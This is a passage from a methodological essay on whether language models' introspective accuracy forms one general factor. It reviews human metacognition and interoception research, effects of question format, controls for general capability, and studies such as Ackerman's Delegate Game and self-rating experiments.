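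One way round this is to estimate a single source of inefficiency, as *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* (2025) did for choices with no right answer, such as whether to take money now or wait for more. It estimated each person's "meta-uncertainty", which is roughly how poorly they know the uncertainty of their own decisions. Meta-uncertainty on the waiting task correlated at 0.58 with meta-uncertainty on a lottery task (95% interval 0.29 to 0.80), although people's choices on the two tasks were barely related. These tasks are closer to introspection than the quiz questions are, because the confidence is about a preference rather than a fact about the world. But the two tasks are also alike, since both involve decisions about money.

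### Later studies and larger batteries

The best confirmation so far comes from *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study that tested people on visual perception, episodic memory, trivia about nutrition and trivia about the global economy. Metacognitive efficiency was correlated across tasks even after controlling for cognitive ability, with up to 15–20% of the variance shared between tasks.

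Shared variance normally means the squared correlation, so 15–20% shared variance corresponds to correlations of about 0.39 to 0.45. In a one-factor model with equal loadings, the factor would account for 39% to 45% of the variance on each task, which is a larger role than readers might infer from the 15–20% figure. But even with a correlation of 0.45, knowing a person's score on one task narrows the likely range of their score on another by only about 11%.

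The lowest correlation was between the two trivia tasks, which looked alike and were equally difficult. If the correlations came mainly from the format of the questions, this pair should have had one of the highest. Lund and colleagues suggest that people may expect to know more about some subjects than others. For example, someone who follows the news might expect to know about economics and be overconfident only on that subject.

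*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* (2026) had the widest range of tasks. It analysed ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 adults, and used confirmatory factor analysis to compare possible structures. It found that metacognitive ability generalised weakly across tasks, with one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive tasks. Hierarchical estimation again gave higher correlations.

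This fits the early experiments, in which perceptual tasks formed one group and memory was separate. But as in the six-test example, two groups of tasks are not enough to tell whether people have a general ability plus two modules or only two related modules.

### General confidence and general accuracy

The most consistent finding in the field is that people who are more confident than others on one task tend to be more confident on the next, whether or not they are right. In the Grenoble study, correlations in average confidence between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.19 to 0.39 and averaged 0.31, twice the plain average for efficiency. In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, 473 people did a perceptual task and judged which of two countries had more inhabitants. Confidence was more strongly correlated between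 the two tasks than anything else measured.

Part of the contrast between confidence and efficiency comes from measurement, because an efficiency score based on 40 answers contains much more error than an average of 40 ratings. The evidence that confidence is general is therefore more reliable, but confidence may not be more general than efficiency. After hierarchical estimation, efficiency in the Grenoble study had an average correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.31 for confidence.

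The two findings concern different things, since someone who is 90% sure of every answer is consistent from task to task but shows no ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. People's beliefs about their abilities can also become less general with experience. In *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs*, people completed a battery of tasks and then revised those beliefs separately for each area, in line with how they had done in it.

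General confidence could make efficiency look general too, since Mazancieux and colleagues note in their review that the two often correlate in practice. If confidence correlates at 0.31 between two tasks, and at 0.3 with efficiency within each task, it would add only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.03 to the correlation in efficiency. Confidence and efficiency would have to correlate at about 0.7 within each task to produce the whole plain average of 0.15.

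### Four possible architectures

The same review sets out four arrangements that could lie behind these results:

- In *strong domain generality*, one metacognitive system monitors every kind of task.
- In *weak domain generality*, each area has its own system, but the systems share some processes in particular circumstances, such as using the speed of a decision as a sign that it was right.
- In *domain specificity*, the systems share nothing.
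- In *spurious domain generality*, something outside metacognition affects every task. A good mood, for instance, might improve both people's answers and their judgements of them.

The first three roughly match the hypotheses of one capacity, a few clusters and many channels. On the fourth, the scores could show a general factor without any general capacity for introspection. Mazancieux and colleagues find no evidence for the strong form. They consider correlations across people weak evidence and favor experiments that compare or disrupt confidence directly.

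The evidence from those experiments is mixed. People can compare their confidence in a visual decision and an auditory one as precisely as they can for two decisions within the same sense. This suggests that both kinds of confidence use a common scale, but nobody has shown the same for perception and memory. Damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex impaired people's metacognition about perception but not about memory. Stimulating the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, altered metacognition about memory but not about vision. Together with the ten-task study, these results fit two partly separate systems better than a single one.

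### Heartbeats, breathing and stomachs

In all the confidence studies, people rate how sure they are, just about different subjects. Research on interoception, the perception of signals from inside the body, is closer to a test battery that covers different kinds of internal state. Researchers can often check these reports against an independent measurement, as an experimenter can after injecting a known concept into a language model.

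Ferentzi, Bogdány and colleagues (2018), in *Multichannel Investigation of Interoception*, tested 118 students on six channels of bodily perception. The students counted their heartbeats without taking their pulse, and rated how full and uncomfortable they felt after each of five drinks of water. They also tasted a bitter herbal liquid, endured pain from a tight cuff, reproduced elbow angles with their eyes closed, and balanced on one leg. These tasks gave ten measures, with 45 pairwise correlations between them.

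Only three correlations were significant, each between two measures of the same channel (0.80 for bitterness, 0.51 for pain and 0.48 for the stomach). Most of the others were between −0.1 and 0.1. A factor analysis found one factor for each of those three channels and no general factor.

The study has serious weaknesses. Its significance threshold was so strict that it excluded correlations below about 0.3. A quarter of the students had no data for the water test, and a standard check of whether the measures had enough in common for factor analysis gave 0.389, when 0.5 is usually the minimum. Several of the measures also don't assess accuracy. For example, tolerating pain for ten minutes instead of five doesn't mean that someone describes it more accurately. Even so, a strong general factor should have produced mostly positive correlations between channels, and there is no sign of that.

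Other studies also mostly find little relation between people's accuracy at sensing different bodily signals. *There is no such thing as interoception* (2025), a review, reports weak or absent correlations between heartbeat tasks and tests of breathing, temperature and other bodily signals. Bruni (2023), in *INTEROCEPTION ACROSS DOMAINS*, found no correlation between accuracy for heartbeats and for breathing in 40 adults, though a sample that small could easily miss one. In *Cardiac and Proprioceptive Accuracy Are Not Related to Body Awareness*, accuracy at sensing heartbeats was unrelated to accuracy at sensing the position of a joint. Illness can also affect perception of some signals and not others. *Impaired gastric and urinary but preserved cardiac interoception in women with endometriosis* reports that women with this disease, which causes pelvic pain, had impaired perception of the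 stomach and bladder but normal perception of the heart.

The main exception is Herbert, Muth and colleagues (2012), in *Interoception across Modalities*. They asked healthy women to drink water until they felt full, and found that those who perceived their heartbeats better drank less. Ferentzi and colleagues did not replicate the link, but they gave each person a set amount of water based on height and asked for ratings, so the two studies measured different things. *Alexithymia Is Associated With a Multidomain, Multidimensional Failure of Interoception* provides another kind of counterexample, since people who have trouble identifying their emotions do worse with several bodily signals.

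People doing a heartbeat counting task can also estimate the number of beats without feeling any of them, if they know the usual resting heart rate and judge the elapsed time. Their scores therefore partly measure general knowledge. Similarly, a language model can predict its own behaviour from general information about language models.

One finding hints that metacognition about the body could be more general than perception of it. In a study by Garfinkel and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, people whose confidence tracked their accuracy for heartbeats tended to show the same pattern for breathing, but not for touch. Bruni found no such link between heartbeats and breathing.

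### What carries over to language models

The human results apply mostly to a narrow part of the question. The four tasks in the Grenoble study correspond to confidence in different subjects, which is only one row in the table of internal states that a battery for models should cover. The results give some reason to expect that a model that detects its mistakes in one subject will tend to detect them in others. They give much less reason to expect that it will also report accurately on injected concepts or upcoming outputs, and the studies of bodily signals are some evidence against this.

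The advice about measurement also applies well to language models. Researchers should report a model's average confidence separately from its accuracy, because developers can train a model to sound more or less certain about everything. They should also ask many more than 40 questions per test. A language model can answer thousands without fatigue, and in the simulations by Mazancieux and colleagues, 400 trials were enough for the plain and hierarchical methods to agree. Relying on the hierarchical method to compensate for short tests would be riskier with models than with people, because it has to estimate the real spread in ability, and 20 related models provide little information about that spread.

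The sizes of the human correlations do not apply to language models. People differ in mood, tiredness and motivation on the day of the test, which can make separate abilities look related. A model with fixed weights does not vary from day to day in these ways, but models differ widely in size and training, which could inflate the correlations even more.

The findings on bodily signals may also make a single factor in language models seem less likely than it is. The heart, stomach and elbow have their own receptors and send their signals along partly separate nerves. In a language model, information about confidence and about an injected concept travels through the same residual stream, where a single mechanism could in principle read both. However, developers can train a model directly on one kind of self-report, and the skill Binder and colleagues trained this way was mostly narrow.

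## When tasks correlate because they share a question format

A model's scores on different introspective tests can correlate because the tests share a question format, even if no single mechanism reads several internal states. Suppose a model has to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer is to be right in one test and how strongly something has disturbed its activations in another. A model that answers 95 to nearly everything will do badly on both, however much information it has about either state. Psychologists use the term "method variance" for differences in scores that come from the form of the question and not from what the test is meant to measure.

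Method variance can closely resemble a general factor. Suppose six tests all require numerical answers, each loads 0.5 on skill with such answers, and the tests have nothing else in common. Every correlation is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The first eigenvalue is 2.25 and the other five are 0.75, so with 85 models parallel analysis would keep one factor, and a one-factor model would fit perfectly. Testing more models would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

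Shared formats can also produce false clusters. Confidence tests usually ask for a number, while injection tests often ask for a yes or no. If the six tests in the earlier example differed in this way, format alone could explain why tests of the same kind correlated more strongly (0.5) than tests of different kinds (0.2). The risk is realistic because Lee and colleagues found a clear correlation between people's scores on two tasks only when both used forced choice.

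### Crossing states with formats

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out a way to separate the two influences. They treated every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of what it measures and how. A high correlation between two tests could come from the traits or the methods, and researchers can tell which only by measuring several traits with several methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix contains all the correlations from such a study.

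For introspection, the traits would be accuracy about each kind of state, and the methods could be four answer formats:

| State | Number rating | Forced choice | Free text | Action without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How likely is your answer to be right, from 0 to 100? | Which of your two answers is more likely to be right? | Describe how sure you are. | The model keeps or withdraws its answer |
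| Injected concept | How likely is it that we injected a concept, from 0 to 100? | During which of two sentences did we inject it? | Describe anything unusual. | The model continues or asks for a fresh run |
| Upcoming output | How likely is your next number to be even, from 0 to 100? | Which of two words would come second in your answer? | Write the second word of your answer. | The model bets on its own next number |
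| Decision weight | How heavily do you weigh floor area, from −100 to 100? | Does floor area or ceiling height matter more to you? | Describe what matters to you in a condo. | The model picks one attribute to look up before choosing |

These 16 tests give 120 pairwise correlations. Repeating each test with new questions gives its reliability. The next table divides the pairs into three groups and lists the correlations expected if only one influence is at work, with a loading of 0.5 in each case.

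| What the two tests share | Part of the matrix | Pairs | Only format skills | Only separate channels | Only one general capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State but not format | Validity diagonals | 24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Format but not state | Heterotrait-monomethod triangles | 24 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangles | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The bottom row matters most for a general factor, because neither a format skill nor a narrow channel can raise those correlations by itself. All three influences may be present at once, and their contributions add up. If every test loads 0.4 on a general capacity, 0.4 on its own state and 0.5 on its own format, the correlations will be 0.32 for tests that share only a state, 0.41 for tests that share only a format and 0.16 for tests that share neither. A researcher who used only number ratings would see 0.41 between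 states and infer a loading of 0.64 on the general factor, although the true loading is 0.40.

Campbell and Fiske wanted to show that traits were distinct, so a test for a single factor has to reverse some of their criteria. They expected two tests of one trait in different formats to correlate clearly above zero, and more strongly than tests that share neither trait nor format. Ideally, the two tests would also correlate more strongly than tests of different traits in the same format, and the traits would show the same pattern of correlations in every format. But if introspective accuracy were a single capacity, two confidence tests in different formats might correlate no more strongly than a confidence test and an injection test. This result would fail Campbell and Fiske's criteria because the tests would not be measuring separate traits, as the general-capacity hypothesis predicts.

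One of their examples is close to the present problem. Researchers interviewed 57 people about their attitudes to their fathers, bosses and peers. In the interviews, attitudes to father and boss correlated at 0.64, which looks like good evidence of a general attitude to authority. When the same study used a checklist of descriptive traits, the correlation was 0.23. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, it was 0.19 or 0.08, depending on which method measured which attitude. Even the two measures of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10, so the 0.64 must have depended heavily on the use of interviews.

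Tasks that observe actions instead of reports can also correlate because they share a format. In an animal experiment that Campbell and Fiske cite, measures of hunger and thirst correlated at 0.54 when researchers used an obstruction box and 0.87 when they used an activity wheel. The second figure is about as high as the correlation between repeated wheel measurements of the same drive. A language model might similarly be quick to withdraw answers, ask for fresh runs and refuse bets, regardless of its internal states.

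### Ratings that move together when the states do not

In the October 2026 version of *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared number ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probes for the same states. They used eight open models from three families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. For the wellbeing probe, they used the model's answers to neutral questions after telling it to be happy or sad.

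After every turn, the researchers asked the model questions such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that earlier questions could not affect later ratings. They read the probes during the model's previous reply and again at the start of its answer to the question.

Ratings of different states in the same turn correlated at 0.23 on average. The matching probe scores correlated at 0.02 when measured after the question and −0.10 when measured before it. Judging by the probes, the ratings moved together more than the states did. For example, ratings of wellbeing and focus correlated at 0.42, while their probe scores correlated at 0.16 after the question and −0.05 before it.

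The correlations among wellbeing, interest and focus averaged 0.40, while those between impulsivity and the other three ratings averaged only 0.06. A habit of giving high numbers should have linked all four ratings about equally, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Wellbeing, interest and focus are all desirable in an assistant, so a model's tendency to describe itself favorably or unfavorably overall might contribute, but the study did not test this.

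The ratings were not very specific either. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with all four probes after the question. The rating had its strongest association with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and randomly reassigning the probes gave 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, a rise of one standard deviation in the wellbeing probe went with a rise of 0.67 in the *focus* rating, while the focus probe had almost no association with that rating (0.03). However, a more sensitive comparison, based on the strength of the associations, found that ratings were linked to their own probes slightly more strongly than expected by chance.

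Similarity between the probes, measured by the correlation between their scores, accounted for only about 11% of the variation in how strongly ratings were associated with other states' probes. Models' ratings of themselves were also associated with their ratings of the user, at between 0.27 and 0.38. For focus, models' ratings of themselves were more strongly associated with their ratings of the user than with their ratings of "the assistant", which presumably means the model itself. Some of what the ratings have in common may therefore come from the rating format or the tone of the conversation.

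The question also changed the states. Probe scores at the start of the model's answer to a rating question differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from those at the start of its next ordinary reply. Asking the model to rate the length of its previous reply shifted them just as far, so the request for a rating seems to cause the shift, whatever its subject. For ratings that were clearly and positively associated with their own probe, the probe accounted for 13.6% of the variance after the question but only 2.0% before it. Researchers who want to know whether a model can report its state during a conversation should therefore measure that state before they ask. Measuring it later could make the model look more accurate than it is on every rating test.

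### From conversation turns to differences between models

These correlations are calculated across conversation turns within each model, so they show how specific the reports are. They do not directly show whether models that report one state accurately also report the others accurately. They are still relevant to that question, because if one influence moves all of a model's ratings up and down together, each rating tracks its own state less closely and accuracy falls on every test. If this influence is stronger in some models than in others, it could create a general factor of accuracy that comes only from the question format.

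Martorell and Bianchi report how closely each model's ratings followed the matching probe before the question, which allows a rough check. The paper does not correlate these scores across the eight models, but doing so gives −0.02 for wellbeing and interest, −0.13 for wellbeing and focus, and −0.18 for interest and focus. The impulsivity scores are too noisy to use because their measurement error is larger than the whole spread between models. These correlations show no sign of a general factor, whether from introspection or from format, but with only eight models, all three 95% confidence intervals include 0.5.

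The study also used only one wording for each state, and the same template and scale for every question, so another format might have given less closely related ratings. After the question, the probes may partly pick up the number the model is about to give. Noise in the probes would also pull their correlations towards zero and exaggerate the contrast with the ratings. However, before the question, the probes for wellbeing and interest correlated at 0.52, and those for interest and impulsivity at −0.53, which would be unlikely if the probes were mostly noise.

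The results may not hold for the largest models. The average correlation between ratings fell by 0.18 with each doubling of size in the Llama models and by 0.07 in the Gemma models. But the ratings did not become more specific to the states they were supposed to describe. The study used compressed 4-bit versions of all eight models.

### Two formats, two rankings

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026) compares question formats across models. Its questionnaire covers 12 kinds of behaviour, such as agreeing too readily with users and refusing requests. For each kind, a model rates 20 direct statements from 1 to 5 and picks one of four responses to each of five scenarios. A typical statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for".

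Models' scores in the two formats were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of −0.067 across all the dimensions. If both formats measured the same tendencies, a model that described itself as wordy in the statements should also have chosen the longer responses in the scenarios. With only five scenarios, unreliable scores could have hidden a weak relationship, but they are less likely to have reduced a strong one to an average near zero.

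The questionnaire measures how models describe themselves, not their introspective accuracy, because a model that claims to be cautious gets the same score whether or not it is. The study also compared the self-descriptions with the models' behaviour, as rated by 151 people who read their replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation across models was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but that estimate was also compatible with zero. These correlations describe the whole group of models, whereas a factor analysis needs a separate accuracy score for each model.

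If one language model grades the free-text answers in every introspective test, its biases could raise all the correlations between those tests. Three language models rated the same kinds of behaviour as the people did. For responsiveness, a broad factor covering adapting to users and engaging with them, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042, uncorrected for multiple tests), but it suggests that language models' self-descriptions and ratings may reflect similar assumptions about what a good assistant is like.

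### Reducing the influence of format

A battery should use several wordings for each question and should not use one template for every state. People should also check a sample of the grades given to free-text answers, preferably without knowing which model wrote each answer.

For ratings, half the questions should run in the opposite direction. A researcher might ask how focused the model is and, in a separate copy of the conversation, how distracted it is. If $s$ is the model's report of its focus, measured from the middle of the scale, and $b$ is a push towards high numbers at that moment, the two ratings are

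$$r_{+} = s + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{-} = -s + b$$

Half the difference between them is $s$, so the push cancels out. Reversed questions can also show that a scale is less reliable than it looks. The 25 models in the questionnaire study also took the Big Five Inventory, a personality test for people. The extraversion scale had an internal consistency of 0.93 when only the statements worded in the direction of the trait were counted. Including the reversed statements reduced it to 0.17, because models tended to agree with both kinds.

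Reversing questions does not help if a model uses only two or three of the available numbers. For this reason, Martorell and Bianchi averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For wellbeing, this average correlated at 0.44 with the probe after the question, compared with 0.35 for the most likely digit. But only 7 of the 25 models in the questionnaire study provided these probabilities, so running a battery on many commercial models would often require sampling repeated answers instead.

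Researchers can estimate the remaining format effects by adding tests that use the same formats but are not about the model's own states, such as rating the length of a reply or the mood of a fictional character. In the factor model, each introspective test could then load on a general factor, a factor for its state and a factor for its format, while the added tests load only on the format factors. The 16 introspective tests would have 48 loadings to estimate from their 120 correlations, so a wrong factor model could fit the data poorly. Estimating the loadings precisely would still take far more independent language models than any study of introspection has used.

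Comparing raw correlations is simpler but can mislead when some formats are more reliable than others. Suppose accuracy about one state has a true correlation of 0.4 with accuracy about another, and question format has no effect. If number-rating tests have a reliability of 0.9 and free-text tests have a reliability of 0.4, number-rating tests of the two states will correlate at 0.36, but a number-rating test of one and a free-text test of the other will correlate at 0.24. The difference in reliability produces this gap, which could be mistaken for method variance. Marsh et al. (2026) extend Campbell and Fiske's framework to latent correlations, which account for measurement error.

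If researchers can run only one test for each state, they should give every test a different format. They could not then separate the factor specific to a state from the effect of its test's format, but no two tests would correlate merely because both required a numerical answer.

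## Separating introspection from general capability and verbal skill

Giving every test a different format removes one reason for scores to correlate, but not the bigger one, which is that some language models are better than others at almost everything. The better models follow instructions more reliably, keep track of longer prompts and guess more accurately how a model like themselves would behave. These abilities raise scores on introspective tests even for a model with no access to its own states. Verbal skill also raises scores, since a model gets no credit for detecting a state it cannot describe in the required terms. A general factor of introspective accuracy could therefore be the same general factor that researchers find in ordinary benchmarks.

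### General factors in ordinary benchmarks

Benchmarks of quite different skills tend to rank models similarly. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 early models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They extracted three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token of a text), and concluded that capability is not a single thing. But the factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, and the factor model fitted poorly.

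Later analyses found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks, and Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that their leading factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor, which implies that any two of them correlate at about 0.58 or more.

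Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests to measure something other than general capability. The tasks were completing visual patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score still correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. Scores on a battery of introspective tests could easily correlate with general capability too. This is not inevitable, because the image version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average.

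The strength of the general factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first principal component captured 90% of the variance. Part of that share reflects release date, since later models tend to score higher on all the benchmarks. When Krakauer removed a linear trend over release dates from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%.

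Krakauer then compared two periods, with seven models in each. The share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% for those released over the following six months. He takes this drop as a sign that developers had begun to specialise. He also reports 64% for later models, but that figure comes from four models on four benchmarks, too few for a significance test.

The fall from 92% to 77% is weak evidence of specialisation. These shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval for a single pair of benchmarks would run from 0.46 to 0.99 at the first correlation and from −0.09 to 0.95 at the second. Krakauer argues that time cannot explain the fall because each period covers only a few months, but the first covers about a year. Over that year, the trend he estimated would raise scores on MATH, a set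 of competition problems, by 34 points.

After he subtracted the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets them as trade-offs that the general factor had hidden, but the subtraction would produce an average correlation of about −0.25 even without any trade-offs. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so what remains of each model's five standardised scores must add up to nearly zero, and if one remainder is high, the others must be low on average. Researchers who want to subtract capability from introspective scores should therefore measure it with separate benchmarks.

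### Controlling for capability

The usual tool is partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among models of equal capability. If $x$ and $y$ are the two scores and $z$ is the measure of capability,

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that $z$ alone would produce. The denominator rescales the result, because each score has less variance once the part related to $z$ is gone.

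The three factors from Burnell and colleagues (comprehension, reasoning and language modelling) can illustrate the calculation, with model size on a logarithmic scale as $z$. Comprehension and reasoning correlate at 0.51. Comprehension correlates with size at 0.70, and reasoning correlates with size at 0.51, so size alone would produce a correlation of 0.70 × 0.51 = 0.36 between them. Subtracting this from 0.51 leaves 0.15, and dividing by 0.61 gives a partial correlation of 0.25. The same calculation reduces the correlation between comprehension and language modelling from 0.43 to 0.14, and the one between language modelling and reasoning from 0.22 to −0.04. Most of what these abilities have in common is therefore associated with size, although 29 models are too few to estimate the remaining correlations precisely.

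Size is a crude measure of capability, however, so controlling for it removes too little of capability's effect. Suppose two introspective tests have nothing in common except capability, and each correlates with it at 0.7. The tests will then correlate with each other at 0.49. Controlling for a perfect measure of capability would reduce this correlation to zero, but controlling for a measure with a reliability of 0.7 would leave a partial correlation of 0.22. With 156 independent models, a researcher would have about an 80% chance of finding this partial correlation statistically significant, and might wrongly report a weak introspective factor.

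Using more benchmarks largely fixes this. Ten benchmarks with loadings like those in the 156-model study would give a capability score with a reliability of about 0.97, and the leftover correlation would be only 0.03. But the benchmarks must draw on the same skills as the introspective tests. Some of Ferrara's models struggled to write the structured replies he asked for, and a multiple-choice science test would not reveal that difficulty.

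Controlling for capability can also remove too much. More capable models may be better at reading their own states, perhaps because they represent those states more clearly. Suppose a real introspective factor correlates at 0.8 with capability, and each test has a loading of 0.7 on that factor. The whole correlation between the tests comes from introspection, yet controlling for capability cuts it by almost half. The two situations look nearly identical in the data:

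| | No introspective factor, noisy capability score | Real introspective factor, perfect capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two tests | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Correlation of each test with the capability score | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Partial correlation | 0.22 | 0.26 |

In practice, even a very large sample could not distinguish these cases without good information about the reliability of the capability score. If capability fully determined how well models introspect, the partial correlation would be zero even with a perfect score and a real factor. It is unclear how closely capability and introspection are linked. The newest Claude models did best in Lindsey's experiments, but in Cacioli's battery, ranking the models by accuracy gave largely the opposite order to ranking them by monitoring.

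The partial correlation is still useful in practice. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's reports can usually look up its benchmark results first. They then need to know how much a good record on one kind of report adds to those results, which the partial correlation estimates.

### Matched models and outside observers

Researchers can also compare only models with similar capability instead of adjusting the scores. This avoids the formula's assumption that every score changes linearly with capability. But it discards most of the sample, and models with equal benchmark scores may still differ in capability if the benchmarks are noisy.

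Different versions of one base model are a closer match because they share most of their knowledge. They differ in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training also changes how a model talks about itself, so matching models this way controls for knowledge but not for differences in how they describe themselves.

A text-only observer like Ferrara's controls for skills that help the observer and the model equally, provided the two are equally capable, but not for skills that help only with the self-report. One such skill is turning a faint internal signal into a number from 0 to 100, which a more capable model may do better on every test. Tasks that require no self-report avoid this problem.

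### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted a method from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the aim is to maximise the team's correct answers. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would probably get wrong.

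Ackerman first gave each model the questions without a teammate to see which ones it could answer. He used 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. In the game, the prompt included an invented first round of 50 questions that showed how often the teammate was right. He correlated the model's decision to answer each question with whether it had got that question right in the test without a teammate.

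Some questions look hard, so Ackerman controlled for each question's subject, answer type, length and share of non-alphabetic characters. For the science questions, he also controlled for human difficulty ratings. Where he had access to token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many of the models still had significant partial correlations, but no correlation exceeded 0.3 on any of the four question sets, and few models succeeded on all four. Surface cues were often at least as influential, and models also misused them. For example, several models skipped more of the questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those.

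Correctness is a poor guide to how sure the model was, so Ackerman also used the entropy of its original answer. Entropy is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when the options are about equally likely. With this measure, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. A battery should also prefer entropy because weaker models' token probabilities were generally worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a score based on correctness penalises these models for having a poor signal as well as for failing to use it.

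Two further comparisons support the use of games. Ackerman asked models directly how confident they were, and found that these ratings mostly depended more on surface cues and less on entropy than the game decisions did. He also tested whether the effect in the game could be mechanical, since when a model can reply with either an answer or the letter for its teammate, a high probability on one answer leaves less for passing. In this version he asked only for the decision, and showed the question again if the model chose to answer. The effect shrank but generally persisted in the models he tested, which he had selected because they did well in the original game.

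The surface controls have the same weakness as a noisy capability score, because question length and subject capture only part of what makes a question look hard. A stricter control would be the share of other models that answered the question correctly. Ackerman's baseline tests could provide that share, since his models answered the same question sets.

His second game, the Second Chance Game, is more directly relevant to a single factor. He told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to anticipate what it would have said. Because answers vary anyway, he compared the results with a version in which he told the model that its earlier reply had been "lost in transmission". Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

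GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results on both multiple-choice sets could not be explained by other strategies, such as guessing at random. The pattern of successes differed from the one in the Delegate Game, and Ackerman concludes that anticipating an answer is a separate skill from judging confidence, and a rarer one. This is suggestive, but the comparison is informal, and it is hard to interpret for OpenAI's models because they were too reluctant to pass questions to a teammate in nearly all of Ackerman's tests for bias. That reluctance could lower their scores in the Delegate Game without affecting their scores in the other game.

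### Self-ratings that may follow the task

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, instead asked for more self-reports. After each answer, 12 models rated seven things from 1 to 10: their effort, understanding, ability and confidence, how pleasant the task was, and how it affected their goals and self-esteem. The questions came from 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, science and moral judgement. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted mistakes better than confidence ratings did.

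The researchers ran a separate factor analysis for each model. In most of the larger models, the ratings formed two groups, one for competence and one for feelings. In several others, all seven ratings fell on a single factor. The clearest single factors came from the three smallest models, in which effort ratings rose and fell with ability ratings instead of moving in the opposite direction. These models more likely misused the scales than had one general sense of how they were doing. If so, poor verbal skill would lower their accuracy on every rating test, which would help create a general factor across models. However, these analyses describe one model at a time, as do the correlations across conversation turns.

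The effort ratings probably follow visible features of the task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ranked the tasks by each model's average effort rating, and the rankings were similar across the 12 models. The agreement score on the standard tasks was 0.83, which means that any two models' rankings correlated at about 0.81 on average, compared with 0.53 for confidence. One model's effort ratings would therefore predict another's well, so privileged access could explain little of how the ratings differ between tasks.

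The length of the question and answer explains little of the ratings' predictive value. With both lengths held constant, effort ratings still improved the prediction of correct answers by 0.088 on standard tasks and 0.083 on hard ones, measured by a version of $R^2$ for yes-or-no outcomes. With outside ratings of difficulty held constant, the improvement was only 0.0075 and 0.0059. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the competence ratings largely keep their predictive value, but the improvement from effort ratings fell by more than nine-tenths. The two analyses may not be perfectly comparable, but a drop this large suggests that most of the useful information in the effort ratings was available to an outsider.

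Some evidence counts against this explanation. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks (a correlation of −0.45 on standard tasks), as expected if effort depends on the model as well as the question. However, larger models also rated their self-esteem lower (−0.54), so the difference may partly reflect how developers train larger models to describe themselves. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not set out to test for introspection and take no position on whether the ratings reflect it.

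### Willingness to answer

Post-training can also make scores correlate by changing whether a model answers questions about itself. If a developer trains a model to say that it is only a program and has no inner states, the model may deny having moods, preferences or injected concepts. Its accuracy would then be at chance on tests of all three, even if its activations contain the relevant information.

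The effect can be large. Suppose half the models in a sample always say "no" and have a $d'$ of zero on every detection test. The rest answer freely, with an average $d'$ of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and their scores on different tests are unrelated. Any two tests will still correlate at 0.67 across the whole sample. Controlling for capability will not help if the models that always say "no" are just as capable as the others. Using $d'$ does not correct for the problem either, because a model that always says "no" gives no sign of what it could have detected.

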